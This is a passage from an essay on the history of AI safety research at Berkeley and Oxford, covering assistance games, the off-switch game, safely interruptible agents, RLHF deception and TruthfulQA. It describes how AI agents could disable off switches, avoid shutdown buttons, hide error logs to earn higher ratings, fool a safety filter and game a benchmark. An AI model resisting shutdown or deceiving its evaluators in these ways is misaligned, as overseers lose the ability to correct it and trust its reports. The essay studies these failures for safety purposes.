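The Leverhulme Trust never mentioned a book, and three of its four awards had nothing to do with AI. Bostrom was famous by then. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) noted that *Foreign Policy* had named him one of its Global Thinkers in the week of the announcement and that *The New Yorker* had just published a long article about him. This publicity came too late to have had much effect on the Trust's decision. His earlier fame may have helped the bid with reviewers, but Cambridge could enter it only because Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh and their partners had a proposal ready when the competition opened to all subjects.

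## Berkeley from 2016: machines uncertain about what people want

Russell's centre took its agenda from his criticism of his own field, where engineers normally give a machine a goal and build it to pursue that goal as effectively as possible. Russell thinks this is the wrong way to build capable machines, because people can't reliably write down everything they want. His textbook gives the example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. This is only a nuisance in a vacuum robot, but a more capable machine also has a reason to resist correction, because, as Russell put it in 2016, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

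In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and whose only goal would be to satisfy human preferences. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) described the centre's objective as turning AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". Proving that a machine benefits people requires a mathematical model of the machine and the people together. The Berkeley group published its model in June 2016, two months before the centre announced its founding grant.

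### A shared goal that only the human sees

A machine could use inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to develop, to infer people's goals and then pursue them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that a robot which watched someone make coffee in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by making the robot serve the person's goal instead of copying it. A harder problem is that the method assumes people behave as though nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't show the robot where the spare supplies are or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate.

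The Berkeley researchers therefore treated the human as a second player, who can help the robot to learn. They called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and later papers usually call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
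- a set of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the human's real goal;
- a reward function *R*(state, human's action, robot's action; θ), which gives both players the same payoff;
- a probability for each combination of starting state and goal, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and goal, and only the human sees the goal. At each step both players see the current state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Because the players share one payoff, the robot gains nothing by pursuing a goal of its own. It has a reason to learn the human's goal, and the human has a reason to reveal it, without any separate reward for learning or teaching.

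Finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game is equivalent to a problem with one decision-maker who can't see everything, which computer scientists call a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The robot therefore needs to track only the current state and the probability of each possible goal. But the single decision-maker has to plan what the human would do under every possible goal. With five available moves and ten possible goals, there are 5¹⁰ such plans for one step, or nearly ten million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by using the fact that the human knows the goal. They also dropped the assumption that she is perfectly rational.

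### Why the human should teach

In an example from the 2016 paper, a woman values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She goes first, and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. If she does what is best in her own turn, she makes two staples. A robot that assumes she is doing this can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. If she had made one of each and the robot had understood the signal, she would have lost 0.02 in her own turn and gained 4.1 in the robot's.

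When both play optimally, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). At the lower limit the two strategies have the same value, because 1 + 50 = 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ). A player who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. The researchers concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from the behaviour that inverse reinforcement learning assumes.

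They tested this on a grid where each square had a different reward. In the first half of the game, a simulated human steered the robot while the robot estimated the rewards. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and moved on its own. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there. An "instructive" demonstrator accepted a lower reward to lead the robot through all the good areas.

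The team tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen goals, with rewards that depended on either 3 or 10 features of the grid. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost because its estimate of the goal was wrong. In both cases, the instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and to more accurate estimates on two other measures. In a separate test, the robot learned best when it assumed that the demonstrator was fairly competent. It learns nothing if it assumes that the demonstrator acts at random, and if it assumes perfection, too many goals explain the same route.

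No people took part in this experiment. An algorithm produced the demonstrations using information about how the robot learned, which few human teachers have. The researchers also acknowledged that their best strategies assume the two players can agree on them in advance, which is unrealistic. This remains a difficulty in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), where the robot's interpretation of an action depends on everything the human would have done under other goals. In the office-supplies example, a woman's choice of one paperclip and one staple means "exactly 0.5" if she ignores the robot and "somewhere near 0.5" if she is teaching it.

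### The off-switch game

The group then used the model to study whether a robot would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the robot has a plan and moves first. It can bypass the human and carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

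Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4, and only she knows which. If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If it waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which raises the average to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she blocks some good plans and allows some bad ones, so waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4.8*e* = 6 − 10.8*e*. Once *e* exceeds about 0.44, the robot does better to act at once. Its willingness to accept correction also depends on its uncertainty. If it becomes 95% confident that the plan is good, acting is worth 8.9, while waiting for a human who errs one time in ten is worth 8.49. The robot now bypasses a human it would have deferred to before, although she is just as reliable.

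| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 6 | 44% of the time |
| 0.80 | 5.6 | 8 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1% |

The general theorem is that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The human's choice gives the robot free and reliable information, which can improve its decision and can't make it worse. A robot that is certain of the plan's value gains nothing by waiting, and it loses nothing only if the human is perfectly rational.

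The researchers also worked out a formula for imperfect humans. Let *U* be the plan's value to the human and π(*U*) the probability that she allows a plan of that value. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess),

where E stands for the average and π′ measures how quickly she becomes more willing to allow a plan as its value rises. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her choices follow the plan's value closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as it might in a lightning strike. The paper's example of a case where waiting is wrong is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task, and the toddler is in no position to judge its driving.

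An extremely uncertain robot would not know which plan to propose. In the group's calculations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more plans to choose from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) mentions many later researchers who had the same trouble designing agents that are useful and also allow people to shut them down. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a proof that only an uncertain robot will leave its off switch alone when the human is not fully rational.

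The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the plan. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each player sees only part of the situation. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this can lead even a machine with the right goal to resist shutdown.

In an invented example, an assistant is about to install a program. Only the assistant knows whether the program has passed its tests, and only the user knows whether her computer is faulty. A tested program is worth 10 on a sound computer and 2 on a faulty one. An untested program is worth 1 on a sound computer and −12 on a faulty one. Not installing is worth 0, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, a user with a faulty computer refuses because the average value to her is −5, so she sometimes turns down a tested program worth 2. The average over all four cases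 is then 2.75. It rises to 3.25 if the assistant installs tested programs without asking and asks only about untested ones. The two share a goal and neither makes a mistake, yet the best arrangement leaves the user out of half the decisions. However, if the assistant sent her the test results, asking every time would do just as well.

### A stated goal as evidence

In practice designers often do write down a goal, and the Berkeley group also looked for a way to use such goals without trusting them completely. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treated a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted. They assumed that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. In symbols,

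P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × *V*),

where *V* is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β is the designer's assumed competence. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the stated reward to the likely true ones.

In the group's simulation, Alice designs a robot for ground that is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The test map is 5 per cent lava, which she never considered. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through the lava. A second robot calculates that a reward with a penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on the ground Alice designed for, so it can't determine whether she wants lava avoided. It plans for the worst of the likely rewards and therefore goes round the lava.

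This cautious robot drove into lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no direct way to recognise lava. Both robots did worse when software first sorted each square into a known type of ground. The literal robot suffered because the software could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot had to infer rewards for raw sensor readings from routes planned on the sorted map, which made it harder to work out the likely rewards and its own uncertainty about them. The same caution would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers thought the robot should ask the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this approach.

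### Carey's objection: the machine may be wrong about its own uncertainty

All these results assume that the robot starts with sensible probabilities and that the true goal is among those it considers. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley charity separate from the university, supported his work.

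In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it, whatever the human orders. In 5 per cent of games the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in these games lowers the average value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays.

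In the game, the machine works 90 per cent of the time and is faulty otherwise. A shutdown button doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty version expects to gain at least 2 by carrying on and nothing by shutting down. If its programmers build in automatic obedience to the button, the human can order the safe action first and press the button if the machine ignores her. This yields 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But if the machine can find a route on which nobody can press the button, the faulty version takes it.

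Carey then tried to remove the machine's reason for avoiding the button. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly. He also tried "utility indifference", which Stuart Armstrong had proposed at Bostrom's institute in 2010. This gives the machine a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected to get by continuing. In Carey's version, this worked if avoiding the button reduced the machine's reward. If avoiding it increased the reward even slightly, perhaps because the machine could use the button's parts for something else, the machine still avoided it.

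Defenders of assistance games can reply that Carey's machine is not uncertain enough, because it doubts θ but not the plus sign. Suppose the faulty machine had given the minus sign a 10 per cent chance, and the human gives the wrong order once in 200 times. Before she gives an order, the probability that the risky action would lose 50 is 5 per cent. After she orders the safe action, it is about 91 per cent, and the machine obeys. A modest doubt about its own programming is enough in this case, because a sensible person would almost never give that order if the plus sign were correct.

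Carey had anticipated this reply, arguing that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no computer can reason through all possible worlds and values. Smitha Milli and colleagues at Berkeley had suggested a different safeguard, in which the machine obeys for a trial period and then checks how well its model has predicted the orders. If the predictions are poor, it obeys permanently. Carey's counterexample is a machine that can't tell two of its actions apart, which will predict every order correctly and still do the wrong thing.

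Researchers call a machine corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or turn it off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, accepts that a machine may fail to be corrigible if its uncertainty about the reward is badly specified. Carey didn't reject assistance games. He wanted a small, thoroughly checked shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the program was wrong, and thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the Berkeley framework. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether uncertainty can replace a dependable off switch, and Carey's example gives good reason to want both.

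### Fully updated deference: what happens once the machine has learned

A robot in the off-switch game waits for the human because the human's choice gives it information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of "fully updated deference". A machine that has already learned everything it expects to learn about people's wishes may still be uncertain about them, but it no longer has a reason to wait for people to decide.

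In the earlier example, suppose the robot can read the human's past messages and misjudges the plan with probability *d*. Bypassing her and relying on the messages is then worth 6 − 10.8*d*, while waiting for her is worth 6 − 10.8*e*. The robot therefore disables its switch whenever it estimates that its own judgement is more reliable than hers. It might still ask her opinion as further evidence, but it would treat her answer as advice. The theorem about free information therefore gives the robot a reason to listen to people, but only in some cases a reason to let them make the final decision.

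One reply is that this is not a failure. If the robot's estimates are right, she gets better results when it ignores her mistakes, and a machine that has learned what she wants will ignore them. The off-switch paper qualifies this, because even a robot that knows her preferences perfectly may lack some fact about the world that she knows, and so might do something she knows to be disastrous. Another reply is that learning may never finish. People want many things and change their minds, so a well-designed machine should nearly always have something left to learn. Russell objects to treating alignment as a one-off procedure for the same reason.

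Neither reply helps if the machine's model of people is wrong. A machine that never considered the true goal can study human behaviour for years and become steadily more confident in a false one. It will then have little reason to defer when people most need to stop it. Carey's objection therefore seems the more basic one. Fully updated deference would be much less worrying if designers could be sure that the machine's starting assumptions allowed for the true goal.

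### Learning from feedback that people can't check

The centre's recent work deals with AI assistants much like those now in use. Companies commonly train such assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a system's answers, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the company trains the system to give answers that the model scores highly. The method rewards answers that look good to the people who judge them.

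*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. Russell and several other Berkeley researchers were co-authors. They modelled evaluators who form a belief about what happened and rate it with some random error, and proved that under certain conditions training must produce at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the system makes its performance look better than it was, and in "overjustification", it goes to unnecessary trouble to impress.

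A system that installs software could have either fault. Suppose the evaluator sees only the log, and gives 10 points for a successful installation and 0 for a visible failure. If the log is clean, she thinks success is 80 per cent likely and gives 8. The system can then earn 8 points for a failed installation by hiding the error messages. If the installation succeeds, it might earn the last 2 points by filling the log with reports of its progress, even if the user would prefer a short log.

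Lang and colleagues also examined whether taking into account what evaluators can and can't see would solve this. In some cases the feedback was then enough to recover the true reward, apart from a constant that makes no difference to behaviour. In other realistic cases several different rewards fitted the feedback equally well, and more feedback of the same kind would not settle which was correct. They ran experiments on the problem and on possible remedies, and warned against applying RLHF blindly where people can't see everything.

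In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on the person's real goal, so it gains nothing by fooling them. The method has been hard to apply beyond tiny examples. Earlier games typically had about ten possible goals or fewer.

### AssistanceZero: an assistance game in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It is a simplified version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. A human has to build a particular house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, following a plan that the assistant can't see. Both can move around and place or break blocks, and both earn +1 for every correct change and −1 for every incorrect one. A grant from Open Philanthropy to the centre helped to pay for the work.

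The team first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that trains a system by trial and error. The assistant learned that most of the blocks it placed were wrong and ended up building almost nothing. It did slightly better when the team rewarded it only for its own blocks, but they warned that such a reward could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

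Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which looks ahead by simulating possible moves. AlphaZero is always given the rules and the score, but the Minecraft assistant isn't told what the human will do next or what house she wants, so the team trained a neural network to predict both. At each step the network estimates the probability of every type of block at every location and of every action the human might take next. The program uses these estimates to simulate many sequences of moves, scores each by its predicted reward, and prefers the actions that do best. It then plays more games and retrains the network on the results.

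Working with the same simulated human, the best PPO assistant built 7 per cent of the house and AssistanceZero built 27 per cent. The human placed or broke 158 blocks, down from 200, and the pair finished more of the house.

These results depend on how well the simulated human resembles a real one. The team recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several ways of imitating them. After ten minutes the people had finished 80 per cent of the house. Simulated humans trained to earn the most reward had finished 99 or 100 per cent, and assistants trained with them performed worst. Simulations that copied the recorded actions reached about 40 per cent, because small errors accumulated. The best approach combined copying with planning and reached 75 per cent. The standard assumption that people act nearly optimally was therefore a poor basis for training an assistant.

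The team then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained much like today's language models. One predicted what a human builder would do next, like software that completes a programmer's code. Another received further training on recordings of an experienced player acting as an assistant. Each worked with the improved simulated human on 1,000 houses.

| Assistant | Share of house finished | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
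|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also tried the assistants. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, once alone and once with each of three assistants: AssistanceZero, the imitation-trained assistant and an experienced human player. The order varied, and nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections: when a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the others itself.

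The comparison somewhat favoured AssistanceZero, since the imitation-trained assistant had learned from only nine sessions with a single human helper. The team left out full RLHF because they thought evaluators would struggle to judge single moves, such as whether an assistant should have stepped left or up. The game also did not test the safety argument that first led the Berkeley group to assistance games. The human could not switch the assistant off, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant never faced a completely unfamiliar kind of goal. The experiment did show that a machine can be useful while remaining uncertain among an enormous number of goals, which many researchers had doubted was practical.

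In June 2026 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) held its tenth annual workshop, for about 250 invited researchers, practitioners and policymakers. By then its founding idea had become part of Russell's textbook, but companies' usual training methods still relied on human ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues have outlined how a language model could play an assistance game instead. Each message would count as an action, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. In place of human evaluators, one language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of which the simulated user couldn't see, so that the assistant would gain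 by finding bugs the user had missed. An assistant could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and training with a poor imitation of a user could leave it unprepared for real users, as the Minecraft simulations had shown.

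## Oxford, 2014 to 2021: technical safety and AI governance

After *Superintelligence* came out, the Future of Humanity Institute worked on several problems at once, while Berkeley's researchers spent years on one model of how a machine could serve people. The institute's technical projects were small and usually had partners elsewhere. They covered how to interrupt a learning machine, how to infer what people want when people make mistakes, and whether language models give true answers. From 2017 another group at the institute studied AI governance and eventually became its largest team.

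### Interrupting a machine while it learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute, examines what a machine learns when people keep stopping it. In Berkeley's off-switch game, by contrast, the machine decides whether to let a person stop it.

They studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it fetched the boxes. An agent could learn to disable its off switch by the same process.

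Orseau and Armstrong avoided this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, rather than an event in its surroundings. Their scheme has three parts:

- a rule *I* for when to interrupt, such as when an operator sends a signal or the robot nears a cliff;
- a substitute policy π*ᴵᴺᵀ*, such as stopping or stepping back;
- a probability θ that the interruption takes effect when the rule calls for it.

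If π is the agent's own policy, its actual behaviour is

θ*I* × π*ᴵᴺᵀ* + (1 − θ*I*) × π.

θ is the chance that the button works once someone has pressed it. It has to start below 1, because an agent that always stopped at the same place would never discover what lay beyond it. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule and substitute policy, θ can rise towards 1 in a way that still lets the agent's own policy become as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. However often people have stopped it, such an agent acts as though nobody will stop it again, so it learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

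Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards a target. The target is the reward *r* that it has just earned plus its estimate for the next state *s*′ multiplied by a discount factor γ.

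| Method | Target | Next action *a*′ used in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) | The best one available |
| Sarsa | *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) | The one the agent actually takes, even if an interruption forces it |
| Safe Sarsa | *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) | One drawn from the agent's own policy, as if nobody had interrupted |

Another example in the paper has two states, which we can call the lobby and the workshop. The agent earns 0.9 for each step it stays in the lobby. It earns 1 for going to the workshop and can keep earning 1 per step, but an interruption in the workshop forces an action that earns 0. With γ = 0.5, always taking the reward of 1 is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying in the lobby forever is worth 1.8.

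Suppose the agent has learned the correct values for a world without interruptions. In the workshop, it values carrying on at 2 and the action that earns nothing at 1. It enters the workshop, and someone interrupts it by forcing it to take the second action. The Q-learning target for entering is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because it uses the value of the best available action. The Sarsa target uses the value of the forced action, so it is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If half the visits end this way, the Sarsa targets average 1.75, which is less than the 1.9 the agent expects from one more step in the lobby. The Sarsa agent therefore learns to stay in the lobby, where nobody interrupts it. Safe Sarsa, the modified method, ignores the forced action and behaves like Q-learning in the long run.

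The guarantee for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action. The last condition limits how quickly the button can become reliable. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one sufficient schedule is θ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* counts the steps and *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1 and natural logarithms, the button works about 86 per cent of the time after a thousand steps and 93 per cent after a million. A smaller *c* makes it more reliable, but the agent then explores the interrupted states less often. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster, an important question for an emergency button.

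They also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent, too demanding for any real computer to run, that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered this as a counterexample to the worry, which they attributed to Bostrom among others, that a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown. It shows that an agent can be very good at learning without resisting. But they designed this agent so that interruptions would not affect its goals, and the result does not cover capable systems designed without this property. They also assumed that the designers had specified the reward correctly, an assumption the Berkeley group had set out to remove.

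The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was also affiliated, described the work in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as a new approach to corrigibility. This was more accurate than the newspapers' name for it, Google's "big red button", because installing a button was never the difficult part. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by other researchers, extended the definition to several agents learning together. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included a small off-switch test and noted that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so. PPO, which did badly in the Minecraft experiment, is one of these methods, as are many of those companies now use to train language models. The Q-learning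 theorem therefore does not cover these systems.

An agent that never expects an interruption won't prepare for one. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every day, they would want it to put down anything fragile first. Orseau and Armstrong thought that scheduled interruptions might need "a completely different solution".

### What people want when they choose badly

Owain Evans used his 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute to develop methods for inferring people's preferences from their imperfect choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allowed for two common failings, false beliefs and inconsistency over time.

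For the second, they used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because 100 is more than 110/2. Asked a month ahead, the same person prefers to wait the extra day for $110, because 110/32 is more than 100/31, but switches to the $100 when the day comes.

In one scenario, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and the doughnuts 6, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to get there. At the start, the café is six steps away and the shop four, so she values the café at 10/7 ≈ 1.4 and the doughnuts at 6/5 = 1.2. At the shop door, she values the doughnuts at 6 and the café, two steps further on, at 10/3 ≈ 3.3. Beth has the same tastes but foresees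 the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how strongly they discount the future and whether they foresee their own lapses, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them would probably have behaved as observed. In a test with three trips, the person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, on the longer route. A program that assumed consistent choices inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as a random error. The new program gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café.

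Evans and his colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them also thought that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. Other experiments gave clearer support. When 120 people rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's behaviour, they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. These tests compared the program with human intuition, so they could not show whether either was right about what someone wanted.

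A few choices often fit several explanations. Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. Armstrong and a colleague later argued that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, since a simple account of someone's behaviour can be wrong about both their wishes and their mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) examined whether a system could learn the mistakes from data. Berkeley's Minecraft experiment later gave some practical support to Evans's concern about assuming that people's choices are near-perfect.

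Evans also worked on a method in which a person blocks a learning agent's dangerous actions until a filter trained on that person's decisions can take over. In experiments, an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

Eric Drexler, also at the institute, doubted that agents were the right subject. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that companies could get most of the benefits of very capable AI from a collection of services that each do a particular task, with little need for a system with its own goals. Sandberg thinks it anticipated many later developments. Language models first reached the public largely as services that answer requests, but companies have since built agents that pursue complex goals with little supervision.

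### TruthfulQA

Language models learn by predicting text people have written. If many people write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a model that predicts text well may repeat it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called such answers "imitative falsehoods" and predicted they would become more common as models grew. Stephanie Lin and Evans were at Oxford, and Jacob Hilton was at OpenAI, which gave the Oxford researchers access to its models.

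The team wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as truthful. The researchers therefore also recorded whether answers were informative.

The best-performing model was the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions when its prompt encouraged truthfulness. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, gave true answers to 94 per cent of them.

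| Who answered | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, prompted to be truthful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Human | 94% | – | 87% |

With the same prompt, larger models gave fewer true answers, a finding that made the benchmark well known. However, the smallest model often avoided false answers by saying nothing useful. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed above 1.3 billion parameters.

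In choosing 437 of the questions, the team had discarded any that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, and this could also have exaggerated the trend. On the 380 questions chosen without this filter, the average truth score fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest. But a separate family of models, which played no part in the filtering, showed the same decline, from 44 to 27 per cent. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. This is good evidence that the models were repeating popular errors and were not just confused by the wording.

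Lin and colleagues thought that training models for truthfulness would help more than size alone, and results for newer models in an appendix supported this. Models that companies had trained on human preferences, or connected to a search engine, scored higher. Among the largest models, scores had begun to rise with size again, but so slowly that a straight-line projection gave a model with 10²⁰ parameters only 48 per cent on the multiple-choice version. By January 2025 the original trend had reversed, and *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the highest scorers were often the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

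By then the test itself was part of the problem. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite of tests, had adopted TruthfulQA in multiple-choice form, which is much easier to mark than written answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), the AI researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent without seeing the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a version that offers one true and one false answer. Even in that version, *Judging by the cover* shows, a basic statistical model can tell true answers from false ones without the question, using six surface features such as length and whether an answer opens with a negation. A high score on the multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model is truthful, and Lin and colleagues had warned from the start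 that even genuine success might not carry over to other subjects.

### A programme on AI governance

The institute also worked on a danger that better engineering would not remove. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI projects in which careful work takes time. In a simple version, two equally able teams compete for a prize of 1, which goes to whoever finishes first. If both take care, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one skips its safety work, it is certain to finish first but has a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that makes the prize worthless, so its expected payoff is 0.7 and the other team gets nothing. If both skip the work, each has an expected payoff of 0.35. Each team therefore does better by skipping the work, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had taken care.

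The result depends on the winner taking the whole prize. If the winner had to give two-fifths of it to the loser, a team that skipped its safety work while the other did not would expect only 0.42, less than the 0.5 it gets when both take care. Neither team would then want to be the first to skip safety work, though if one did, the other would still gain by doing the same.

Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which covered both forecasting and policy. He published its research agenda the next year. Katja Grace, Dafoe, Evans and others surveyed AI researchers, who expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave some probability to extremely bad outcomes. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities corrected several common beliefs about competition with the United States. Cullen O'Keeffe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which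 companies would agree in advance to share exceptionally large profits from AI with humanity.

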